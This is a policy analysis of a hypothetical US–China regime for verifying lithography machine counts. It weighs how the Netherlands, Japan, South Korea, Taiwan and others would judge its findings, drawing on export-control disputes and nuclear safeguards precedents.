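# Would a US–China lithography verification regime reassure allies and other countries?

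## What would the two countries be verifying, and why would anyone else care?

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that prints a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Only a few companies make lithography machines, and the best AI chips need the best machines. Researchers who study international agreements on AI have therefore proposed counting these machines as one way to check how much computing power a country could build. In the simplest version, only the United States and China take part, and they inspect each other's machines. That might satisfy both governments, but Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and everyone else would receive only the result. The question is whether they would have good reason to believe it, or whether someone other than the two rivals would have to check.

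### What a lithography machine does

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. To add one, a chipmaker deposits a film of material on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and puts it into the lithography machine. The machine sends light through or off a master pattern, called the mask, and projects a shrunken image of it onto the wafer. The chipmaker then develops the photoresist, etches away the unwanted material, and starts again on the next layer. Going from wafer to finished chips can take six months, according to the *Strategic report* for 2025 from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the lithography machine market.

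A formula called the Rayleigh criterion governs how fine the pattern can be:

CD = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k₁ covers everything else engineers can improve in the process. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines mostly use light of 193 or 248 nanometres. The best of them, immersion machines, hold a thin layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to about 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, or 0.55 in the newest "High-NA" models. For the same k₁, an immersion machine's finest line is about three and a half times as wide as a standard EUV machine's.

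Chipmakers can close part of that gap by splitting one layer's pattern across several exposures, a technique called multiple patterning. The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* describes Chinese firms doing this on older ASML machines. It lets them print details a half or a quarter of the normal size, but makes production slower and more complex. So a verifier could not ignore DUV machines. Even chipmakers that have EUV use DUV for most layers. In a March 2026 podcast interview, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel estimated that a "3 nm" wafer has about 70 lithography layers, of which 20 use EUV.

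### From a count of machines to a limit on chips

Every wafer has to pass through a machine once for each exposure, and a machine can expose only so many wafers an hour. That gives a ceiling:

wafers per year = machines × wafers per hour × hours in use per year ÷ exposures per wafer

For example, a country with ten EUV machines could make about 296,000 wafers a year (10 × 75 × 7,884 ÷ 20), using Patel's working figures of 75 wafers an hour, machines running 90 percent of the time (7,884 hours a year), and 20 EUV exposures per wafer. Patel also estimated that a large data centre with one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about two million EUV exposures for its processors and memory. Three and a half machines could do that in a year, so hiding even a handful would be worthwhile.

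The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. ASML rates its main current EUV model at 220 wafers an hour, almost three times Patel's figure, and at that speed the same ten machines could process about 867,000 wafers. The gap presumably reflects older machines and slower exposures in real production. But an inspector who wants an upper limit on output has to assume the rated speed, so a limit based only on the number of machines would be about three times actual output. Usage records could tighten that limit if the inspected country provided accurate ones.

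Upgrades are a second difficulty, because a country could keep only the machines it had declared and still produce more each year. ASML's current model is 37 percent faster than its predecessor, and the company also sells upgrades for machines already in customers' plants. Roger Dassen, its finance chief, said on the October 2026 results call, transcribed in *ASML Holding NV* (2026), that a version arriving in 2027 would raise throughput from 230 wafers an hour to 260. The declaration would therefore have to cover each machine's configuration.

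With those corrections the method looks sound, and published work supports it. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that inspectors could bound a plant's output by counting its lithography machines or simply measuring its floor area. They add that inspectors who found an EUV machine could tell what kind of chip the plant can make. The bound does not cover imported chips, which are most of what matters in the US case.

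### Who makes the machines and where they stand

ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Its *Financial performance* for 2025 records sales of 48 EUV and 279 DUV lithography machines. Sales have grown since. ASML sold 67 new machines of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026 and 86 in the second (ASML, 2026). On the October call, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said he expected to ship about 65 systems over the year, apparently meaning EUV alone.

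The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon make DUV machines. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Netherlands and Japan as the only suppliers of advanced lithography equipment. Chinese makers are trying to join them. The Economist reports that SMEE, a state-owned firm, is making progress on a DUV machine for chips of the 28 nm generation, which is far from the leading edge. In *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), a business news report from China's Caixin, Fouquet dismissed the Chinese effort as not significant. His view should be discounted somewhat because he is talking about his own competitors. Patel thought China might have some EUV machines by the end of the decade. The date matters a good deal to a verifier because, while ASML is the sole source of EUV machines, its customers have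 nearly all of them. Once a Chinese firm builds its own, the total depends on what China declares.

The DUV fleet is harder to account for. ASML estimates that about 95 percent of the machines it sold in the last 30 years are still in use, and customers often resell those they no longer need. At a few hundred sales a year, that means thousands of machines, some with their second or third owner.

The EUV fleet is small by comparison. Patel put it at 250 to 300 machines in early 2026. A clean split by country is hard to come by, but several partial figures point the same way:

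- TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, estimated that it had about half of all EUV machines then in operation, as Cutress reported in *TSMC* (2020). Its leading-edge plants at the time were in Taiwan.
- South Korea accounted for 43 percent of ASML's sales in the second quarter of 2026 and Taiwan for 30 percent, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. China's share was 14 percent.
- In the first quarter South Korea's share was 45 percent. heise online's *Lithography systems* connects this with the two big memory makers based there, Samsung and SK Hynix, and attributes two-thirds of that quarter's machine revenue to EUV.
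- SK Hynix was the first memory maker to install a commercial High-NA machine, at its plant in Icheon, and Samsung received one soon afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

Well over half of the world's EUV machines are probably in Taiwan and South Korea, though none of these figures is a complete count. The TSMC estimate is six years old, and the company has since expanded abroad. Quarterly sales can change a lot because of a few large orders.

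Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China, but the country has bought DUV machines in bulk. According to Tom's Hardware, China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, compared with 12 percent for the United States.

Under a strictly bilateral regime, American inspectors in China would find a large DUV fleet and, officially, no EUV machines. Chinese inspectors in the United States would find a minority of the world's EUV machines. Neither side would see the plants that matter most. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, notes that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that American companies depend on those chips for their AI systems. A ceiling calculated from machines on American soil would therefore give Beijing little idea of how much computing power the United States could acquire. This would be a problem for China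 itself, regardless of what other countries thought. To fix it, the two governments would need access to machines in places that are not parties to the deal, or a separate count of imported chips.

### How the regime would work

No such regime exists. It is a thought experiment built from researchers' ideas, not from any government's negotiating position. (The US–China talks of 2026 are separate and discussed later.) The closest match in framing is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest reading as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments could verify a bilateral agreement. However, it focuses mainly on tracking AI chips and data centres.

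Other proposals are more directly relevant to lithography machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on access to EUV machines, on-site inspection of chip plants, and plant shutdowns that outsiders could confirm from satellite images and electricity use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes halting production at any plant the regime cannot track. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a similar rule in a draft treaty, but assigns the monitoring to a treaty body instead of two rivals.

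Cut down to two parties and one kind of machine, these ideas suggest a sequence like this:

1. Each government declares its lithography machines, with the maker, model, serial number, location and installed upgrades of each. The list includes second-hand machines and machines in storage.
2. Inspectors from the other country visit the declared sites, match serial numbers to the list and attach tags that show tampering. Wasil and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear inspection, where seals with unique identifiers reveal whether anyone has opened a container.
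3. Inspectors come back, sometimes on a schedule and sometimes at short notice. They check that the tagged machines are still in place, that no untagged ones have appeared, and that records of use fit the declared output. Wasil and colleagues cite New START, the US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, which allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and the short-notice "challenge" inspections available under the chemical weapons ban. Between visits, each government studies satellite images and customs data for signs of plants that the other has not declared.
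4. Each government reaches a finding about the other: it has kept the rules, it has broken them, or the evidence leaves the question open.
5. If a government suspects a breach, it asks the other for an explanation or an extra visit, probably in private at first. If the answer does not satisfy it, it can bargain, go public, retaliate or leave the agreement.

The third step is the hardest technically, because a cheat would leave the illegal machines off the list. *How to Catch a GPU* judges that covert plants cannot produce frontier AI chips today, since plants that could are too large and complex to build in secret. That is reasonable for a whole secret plant with EUV machines, but less reassuring for DUV, where a cheat could put a few undeclared immersion machines inside a declared plant that makes ordinary chips. Only inspectors walking the floor would be likely to notice them.

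### Finding a violation and telling others about it

Suppose the technical side works, and American inspectors find a dozen untagged immersion machines in a Chinese plant. Washington could announce the discovery, or it could agree to say nothing if Beijing removes the machines or gives way on tariffs or some unrelated dispute. If Washington stayed silent, both governments would declare that the agreement is working well, and officials in Tokyo and Taipei would read the same statement they would have read in a year with no violation.

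Detection means that an inspecting government finds a breach, while assurance means that someone who did not do the inspecting has justified confidence that the rules are being kept. Most writing on AI verification is about detection. Scher and Thiergart, for instance, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the agreed rules. That definition is right for a bilateral deal, but it does not cover the confidence of anyone outside the deal.

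An outsider can't tell from a clean report whether there was no violation, the inspectors missed one, or they found one and their government kept quiet. Better tags and more frequent visits make it less likely that inspectors will miss a violation, but they don't stop the inspecting government from concealing one, and may even give it more secrets to bargain with.

Outside countries (all those not party to the deal, including American allies and Taiwan) would have practical reasons to care which history is true. Some host the plants or license the export of the machines, and the two powers would probably want their cooperation. Others would plan their own defence and AI programmes on the assumption that the limits were holding. They might want an outside check, meaning any way for someone other than the two parties to test the parties' findings. That could be a full international inspectorate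 or something much lighter.

Governments have faced a version of this problem with nuclear material. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection used to verify that nobody is diverting this material to weapons. The best evidence on how outsiders come to accept an inspector's findings comes from three organisations that apply safeguards.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is the global nuclear inspectorate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material.

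The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, dates from the same year. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and safeguard civil nuclear material across the European Union. To outsiders, this can look like a group of friendly states inspecting itself.

The Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) is closer to the lithography case, because two former rivals created it to watch each other. Inspectors from each country have visited the other's nuclear sites through the agency since the early 1990s. The IAEA also sends inspectors and checks the findings of both ABACC and Euratom, so neither agency makes the final judgment about its own members.

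## What would each outside country need to be convinced of?

The Hague, Seoul and Taipei would read the same clean finding differently, because they have different things to lose. Their possible worries fall into four groups:

1. China has more machines, or makes more chips, than the deal allows.
2. The United States does.
3. Each government knows that the other is cheating and lets it go, because it would rather keep the deal.
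4. Both governments keep the deal, but they struck it at other countries' expense.

Inspection is best suited to catching plain cheating. American inspectors would have a strong motive to find hidden Chinese machines, and outside countries would benefit somewhat from that rivalry. Checking the United States is harder, because counting the machines on American soil would miss the chips the country imports.

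American and Chinese inspectors cannot guard against collusion between their governments, because those governments could suppress what the inspectors found. Inspectors from other countries could help if they saw enough of the same evidence.

Inspections can't protect an outside country from a deal whose terms harm it. If Washington got Beijing to accept a limit on lithography machines by promising to sell Taiwan fewer weapons, Taiwan would be worse off even if every machine in China were exactly where it was listed. A government with this worry needs a say in the terms, or separate promises about its own interests. It may still complain about the inspections, because that is more polite than accusing an ally of betraying it, and in that case better inspections won't satisfy it.

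### Allied export controls since 2023

The allies already help limit China's access to lithography machines, and their experience gives some idea of how they would react to a deal made without consulting them.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of equipment for making advanced chips, which for logic chips meant the 16 nm generation and below. It acted alone, and it did not control lithography. In 2019, Dutch and Japanese firms had more than 99 percent of the world market for steppers and scanners, the main types of lithography machine, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Those firms could also have started making the other tools that American companies could no longer sell to China. CSIS estimated that with their help China might have recovered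 in a year or two instead of decades.

In late January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to join the US export controls. Some officials preferred to call this an "understanding" rather than a "deal" because details remained open, and all three governments kept the contents quiet. People who knew the contents told CSIS that the agreement would restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment to China and stop Dutch and Japanese firms from replacing American suppliers there. CSIS inferred from the technology and the law that the restrictions probably covered EUV and immersion DUV machines. The Netherlands had already stopped granting EUV licences for China in 2019.

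National rules followed later in 2023. The Dutch government required licences for more kinds of chipmaking equipment, using an article of EU law that lets member states control unlisted goods for public security. Japan did the same for 23 types of equipment under a 1949 trade law. Both examples come from CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, which concludes that allies generally can restrict chip equipment if they want to. It attributes much of the remaining difference from American policy to willingness and enforcement capacity.

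CSIS thought that the parties to the 2023 understanding stayed quiet to make China less inclined to retaliate. The Dutch and the Japanese might well prefer to see the evidence privately than to have every finding published in a report that forced them to react.

Many in Congress think these controls are too weak. The Vandenberg Coalition, an American group that supports tighter rules, complains in its *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) that China has imported hundreds of immersion DUV machines from the Netherlands and still gets them serviced. In April 2026 a Republican and a Democratic senator announced a bill to close such gaps, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026).

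The version that a House committee took up that month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would work like this:

- Within 90 days, American agencies list the "chokepoint" equipment that China cannot make for itself at scale, and the Chinese plants that make advanced chips.
- American diplomats ask each allied supplier country to control that equipment for the whole of China, to presume against any export to the listed plants, and to require a licence for servicing machines there.
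- If an ally has not done so after 240 days, with one possible extension of 60, the United States imposes the controls itself on that country's products.

Press reports usually give the deadline as 150 days, the figure in the bill as introduced. The last step would rely on the Foreign Direct Product Rule, through which Washington claims control over goods made abroad with American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that a firm such as ASML or Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, could in theory face fines, seizure of assets or the loss of American technology. By CSIS's reading, the December 2024 version of the rule covers foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip, and practically every chip counts as American-origin.

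In early December 2026, supporters of the MATCH Act were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill and pass it before the holiday recess, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee had just endorsed a set of chip measures for the same defence bill, but Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) does not name the MATCH Act among them.

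The Dutch government is angry about a US bill to curb ASML's sales. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Rob Jetten calling the bill "extremely unwise". The quarrel is real, although this Chinese state outlet has every reason to publicise it. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Politico reporting relayed in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

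The White House told European officials that Congress was acting on its own, according to 葉. Even if that is true, it would not reassure anyone worried about a bad bargain. Congress is pressing allies to give up sales to China, but the US government has approved the sale of some high-end Nvidia chips there, as Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* notes. A Dutch official could reasonably suspect that Washington would trade away restrictions it had forced on ASML if Beijing offered enough.

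Under the House text, an ally could get the 60-day extension only if American officials certified that it was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to adopt the controls. Congress would be asking allies for proof of compliance, so they could reasonably want more than Washington's word in return.

None of these statements on export controls deals with two rivals inspecting each other's lithography machines, so we have to infer what each government would want from such a regime by looking at its trade, law and security position.

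### The Netherlands

A limit on the number of machines in China would in practice limit ASML's business there. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, as Quell reports. JPMorgan estimated that the MATCH Act's controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to 葉, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. A US–China deal might do similar damage, or it might be looser than the bill and let ASML sell replacements and upgrades, in which case the Dutch government could welcome it. Either way, two foreign governments would be deciding how much the Netherlands' most valuable listed company could sell in China, and the Dutch would probably object to that more than to any flaw in the inspections.

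The Dutch would also care about Chinese cheating. Sjoerdsma has said that the Netherlands shares the American aim of keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands, and the Dutch would feel foolish if they had given up sales for a limit that China was ignoring.

The Dutch would be better informed on that point than any other outside country. The government knows which machines it has licensed since its controls began. ASML knows what it sold, to whom and in what configuration, and its engineers keep visiting because the DUV machines need constant servicing. If the Dutch were shown China's declaration, they could check it against ASML's records for missing serial numbers. Those records are probably less reliable for machines that customers have resold, and they don't cover machines made by Nikon, Canon or Chinese firms, but they would be enough to expose a crude false declaration. The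 Dutch have also tested an ally's claims with their own intelligence before, in a dispute over a missile treaty discussed later.

The MATCH Act could take away part of this knowledge. The House text would require a licence for servicing at China's advanced plants, with the same presumption of denial as for exports. If ASML's engineers stopped going, the Netherlands would lose its regular view of the plants that matter most. Supporters of the bill might answer that machines soon stop working without servicing, and that this limits China more surely than counting machines does. They may be right, but the Dutch would still know less about which machines were running, especially if Chinese technicians learned to maintain them.

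The Netherlands could withhold export licences, servicing and ASML's records. Without those records, a regime would depend much more on what China declared. Dutch leverage is limited, though, because ASML depends on American components, software and customers. China can also put pressure on the Netherlands. Tan Jian, then China's ambassador in The Hague, warned that Dutch alignment with American controls would "not be without consequences", according to CSIS.

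### Japan

Japan has some of the same commercial worries. Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron face the same pressure from the MATCH Act as ASML, 葉 reports, and a limit covering DUV machines would affect Nikon and Canon directly. Japan is also China's neighbour and an American military ally, so Tokyo would probably worry more than The Hague about Chinese cheating. It would also have reason to fear collusion, since Japan could be left exposed if Washington concealed a violation.

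Nikon and Canon have sales records much like ASML's, but Japan could also provide more unusual evidence from elsewhere in the supply chain. According to CSIS, Japanese firms dominate the tools that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it after exposure, as well as the electron-beam tools used to make masks, and they excel in ultra-pure chemicals. Every lithography machine in production needs coating and developing equipment, so a Chinese plant that had bought far more of this equipment than its declared machines could use would warrant an inspection. Chemical shipments would also give a rough idea of how much a plant was actually producing, since it uses up chemicals with every wafer. This evidence would be circumstantial at best, because Chinese firms stockpile, can buy from other suppliers, and also need photoresist for older types of chips. But it would come from outside the two governments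 and would not require access to any Chinese plant.

Japan could withhold all of these goods, though its law makes it easier to restrict types of equipment than particular customers. It can require a licence to export a given type, as it did in 2023. Its list of restricted customers covers only those linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, so Japan has no direct equivalent of the American blacklist of Chinese chip firms.

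### South Korea

Samsung and SK Hynix have plants in China, and much of their business there depends on decisions in Washington, which puts Seoul in an awkward position. When the American controls began in 2022, Washington gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year authorisations to keep buying American equipment for their advanced plants in China. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, the American official in charge, said the next step would probably be a cap on how advanced the chips from those plants could become.

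Because these South Korean chip plants are in China, American inspectors would visit them under the bilateral regime. Chinese officials would escort the inspectors as they counted lithography machines in rooms that contain many of the owners' trade secrets. SK Hynix might worry that an inspector could learn something that would help Micron, its American competitor.

A cap on the machines in China could cause worse trouble, because every machine in a South Korean-owned plant there would take up a place that Beijing might rather give to a Chinese firm. China could then comply by forcing out Samsung and SK Hynix, and American inspectors would find no violation. Seoul would need the terms to specify how these plants' machines count toward the cap and who decides when the total has to fall.

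South Korea would know more than most countries about some of what the regime covers. Samsung and SK Hynix know exactly what their plants in China contain, so they could contradict a false report about those plants. They don't know this about plants owned by Chinese firms. In South Korea, they make much of the memory used in AI systems, and their orders would give some idea of how fast American companies were adding computing power.

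Those order books and access to South Korea's large EUV fleet are the main things Seoul could withhold from the two powers. It could also threaten to restrict memory exports, but that would hurt its biggest companies first.

### Taiwan

Taiwan has the most to lose. Advanced chips matter to China's military as well as its economy, and Taipei would want to know about a Chinese violation before it changed the military balance. Taiwan would also have the strongest reason to fear that the United States had made concessions at its expense to get the deal. Chinese leaders claim the island, and an American president eager for an AI agreement could offer them several things that would seriously harm Taiwan but do little harm to the United States. Inspections could reassure Taipei about machines in Shanghai without reducing this fear.

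The regime could even add to the danger Taiwan faces. If it covered TSMC's EUV fleet and its production for American customers, Beijing would want proof that the figures were right, which could include a list of machines by building and serial number. Such a list is commercially sensitive for most countries, but Taiwan's would also show an attacker where the island's most valuable targets are. Taipei would need to know who would hold that information before it worried much about what the inspectors found.

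TSMC also knows how many advanced wafers it ships for each American company, so Taiwan could judge American compliance better than the Chinese inspectors could, and perhaps better than some American officials. Taiwan has much less direct evidence about China's plants.

Taiwan's obvious leverage is access to TSMC's production data and, in an extreme case, to its chips. Using that leverage against the United States would be dangerous because Taiwan relies on American protection. So far Taiwan has gone along with American controls, and it publicly promised to support enforcement of the 2022 rules. CSIS says the allies have no controls on advanced chips that apply to China as a whole, with Taiwan a partial exception. This report later discusses how Taiwan could take part in verification at all, given its legal status.

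### Germany and countries with no chip industry

Germany's stake is mostly industrial. Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines, and Trumpf, which makes lasers for them, are both German. Zeiss has warned that the American measures would burden European high-tech firms disproportionately, according to Xinhua. Germany would probably share most Dutch worries about a limit on machines. The two suppliers know how many sets of optics and lasers they have delivered, which gives a ceiling on how many new EUV machines ASML can have built and is useful mainly as a check on ASML's own figures. It is hard to imagine Germany withholding those parts, since that would hurt its Dutch partner first.

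Most countries have little or no chip industry. They buy chips, rent computing power from abroad, or do without. They might fear scarcity, since if two rivals limit the world's production and divide the permitted output between themselves, everyone else could pay more for what is left. Their own security may also depend on whether the limits hold. Although they have the least power to insist on an outside check, they would gain the most from one, because they have no ASML or TSMC to consult and would otherwise have to rely on published findings, satellite images or whatever a friendly government chose to share.

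A few countries have something to bargain with. Kazakhstan, for example, has large reserves of minerals needed for advanced chips, and the US and China have both been courting it.

### What these governments have signed

The United States is organising its partners through Pax Silica, an initiative that the State Department launched in December 2025 to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. It began with seven signatories, including Japan and South Korea, and is not binding. The Dutch at first took part without signing. Sjoerdsma signed for the Netherlands in June 2026, on a trip to Washington during which he also lobbied against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). By then Germany and the EU had also joined (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Taiwan's standing is unclear. Tom's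 Hardware reported that Taiwan had been invited but had not signed, while Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts it as part of the group.

On 15 November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They agreed to protect sensitive technologies, the means of manufacturing them, and infrastructure such as ports and energy networks. The declaration proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience. It sets no common list of controlled goods and no binding limit on exports to China, as 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) points out.

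According to the Chinese report, which cited the Financial Times, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days. 박 (2026), in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, gave a slightly later date for the three countries. On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still gave the number of signatories as ten, so the Europeans may not have signed.

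Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also from that month, comes closer to addressing verification. It lists nine governments that signed on 9 November, including the Netherlands, Japan, France, Canada and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. The signatories call for progress on verification and for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" of AI. Both calls concern AI models and the companies that build them, and the text does not mention lithography.

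| | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Signed June 2026 | Expected; unconfirmed | Signed |
| Japan | Original signatory | Signed | Signed |
| South Korea | Original signatory | Signed | Not a signatory |
| Taiwan | Accounts differ | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |
| Germany | Member by June 2026 | Expected; unconfirmed | Not a signatory |

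So the two November declarations, as published or reported, and the MATCH Act dispute don't show where any of these governments stands on bilateral lithography verification. One of them may have stated a view elsewhere or hold one privately. The Paris text is weak evidence that the Netherlands and Japan would favour an outside check, since they have accepted the principle of independent evaluation for AI models. But endorsing a principle in a declaration is much easier than demanding that Washington apply it to a deal it wants.

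A country may also face consequences for joining anything that includes both powers. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft American letter to the 35 countries that had signed a looser statement on AI in June. The draft warns them that they cannot belong to Pax Silica and also join China's rival AI framework: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (Stanciuc 2026, *Pax Silica*). Kazakhstan had just joined both. Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent or whether the wording would change, and the State Department declined to comment. An inspectorate that both powers had agreed to would differ from China's framework, but a small country that had received such a letter might still hesitate to propose one before Washington did.

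Complaints about exclusion have come from several sides. 观察者网 reports that some EU members worry that Washington's rules for the San Francisco group are too broad and would restrict their own technology policy. Šefčovič has asked for cooperation with Washington "on an equal footing". Bean records criticism that Pax Silica leaves out Canada and Mexico, though Canada was invited. The clearest Asian complaint comes from China's foreign ministry, which objected to closed and exclusive circles in AI. These complaints concern export rules and membership of the American coalition, and do not show that European or Asian allies protested at their absence from the year's meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. But governments that resent Washington for setting their export rules through Congress would probably resent it at least as much for settling those rules with Beijing.

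## When should an outsider believe a clean report from two rivals?

Suppose Washington and Beijing make the deal anyway, and after a year each announces that the other has kept the rules. An official in Tokyo or The Hague might reason like this:

1. Rivals want to catch each other cheating.
2. They have the means to do so.
3. A government that catches the other cheating will announce it.
4. Neither government has announced anything, so both must be complying.

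Each rival probably has the motive and the means to detect the other's violations. The assumption that it would announce them is much weaker, because a government can badly want to find a violation and still have good reasons to keep it quiet.

### Motive and means

The United States would have military reasons to look for undeclared Chinese machines, and American officials who had vouched for the deal would be embarrassed if a journalist found them first. Chinese officials would have similar reasons to look for undeclared American machines. Inspectors from states friendly to the inspected country would have less incentive to look hard, which is the best reason for outsiders to take a clean report from two rivals seriously.

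The incentive could fade, though. *The ABACC experience* (Nascimento Plum and de Resende, 2016) credits the creation of ABACC with turning the long rivalry between Brazil and Argentina into a "profound strategic partnership". If a lithography deal did the same for the United States and China, third countries would have less reason to rely on the two governments' suspicion of each other.

The governments might also agree not to look. Each may want to hide military work at one plant, and inspectors could skip one in each country. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from the more familiar kind, in which a supervisor finds something and misreports it. An agreement not to look is harder to expose because no inspector has a finding to leak. In the paper's model, whoever relies on the supervisor can ignore this danger if supervision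 is likely to produce information cheaply. That probably describes counting machines in a declared plant, but not searching for undeclared plants.

Rivals also need the means to catch cheating. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* says that in agreements such as the US–Russian nuclear treaties, it matters whether the parties can detect a significant violation and do so in time. Nobody has run inspections for hidden lithography machines, so any detection rate is a guess, especially for immersion machines inside a declared plant. Timing matters because a country that cheats keeps the chips it has made even after it is caught.

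### Will a government announce what it finds?

The United States has repeatedly known about secret nuclear weapons programmes and helped to keep them secret. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) uses declassified documents to examine 13 cases from the late 1960s onwards, and finds that Washington hid what it knew in five and shared it in the other eight.

Their explanation starts from a model with three states. An enforcer sees a violation that a bystander cannot see, and decides whether to reveal it. Exposure may make the violator back down. If it doesn't, the bystander may break the rules too, either because it now feels threatened or because it has learned that fewer states keep the rules than it thought. The enforcer wants as many states as possible to comply. So it hides a violation when the violator won't back down and the bystander would react to the news, and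 reveals it otherwise. The 13 cases fit this pattern:

| | Violator likely to back down | Violator unlikely to back down |
|---|---|---|
| Others unlikely to follow | Revealed: Algeria, Libya | Revealed: Argentina, Brazil |
| Others likely to follow | Revealed: North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq after 1990 | Hidden: India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |

The US response to Israel's nuclear weapon shows why one government might keep another's secret. By 1969 the US government had concluded that Israel had the weapon, and Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, thought no Israeli prime minister could give it up. He wrote that summer that public knowledge was "almost as dangerous as possession itself." American officials feared that if it became known, Egypt and Syria would seek Soviet nuclear protection and other countries would refuse to sign the Non-Proliferation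 Treaty. President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir agreed to keep the weapon secret.

Carnegie and Carson doubt that Washington was simply protecting its friends, because India and Iraq were not allies. This matters here because China isn't an American ally either.

Even the eight revealed cases are less reassuring than they look, because Carnegie and Carson count private sharing with other governments as publicity. When the Americans discovered South Korea's nuclear programme in 1975, they quietly consulted possible suppliers and had officials leak the story to the press. News of a lithography violation, if shared only privately, might reach the Dutch, whose help Washington would want, but not Kazakhstan.

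The evidence covers one country watching third countries, without any mutual inspection, so it can't show how often Washington would hide a Chinese lithography violation. The model's enforcer would rather have one violator than two, but in a lithography deal the United States would itself be the main victim, so it might prefer to leave. That makes silence less likely than it was with Israel. But Washington could decide that a dozen hidden machines matter less than the limits China is still observing. It would also have to consider the reaction abroad, because a Dutch government that had given up sales for the deal might resume them if it learned that China was cheating.

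Rivals have also kept quiet about each other's violations. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and described the enormous scale of the programme, which violated a 1972 treaty. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman 2010) recounts that the British quietly told the Americans, but President George H. W. Bush did not raise the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev at their Malta summit that December. The two Western governments protested in private in May 1990, and their experts first visited the sites in January 1991. Other countries had known of Western suspicions since an anthrax outbreak in 1979, but the two governments kept Pasechnik's much stronger evidence private for months. Hoffman notes that the leaders at Malta had other pressing issues, including Germany's future and Gorbachev's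 waning power. An American president trying to save an AI agreement could easily find similar reasons to stay quiet.

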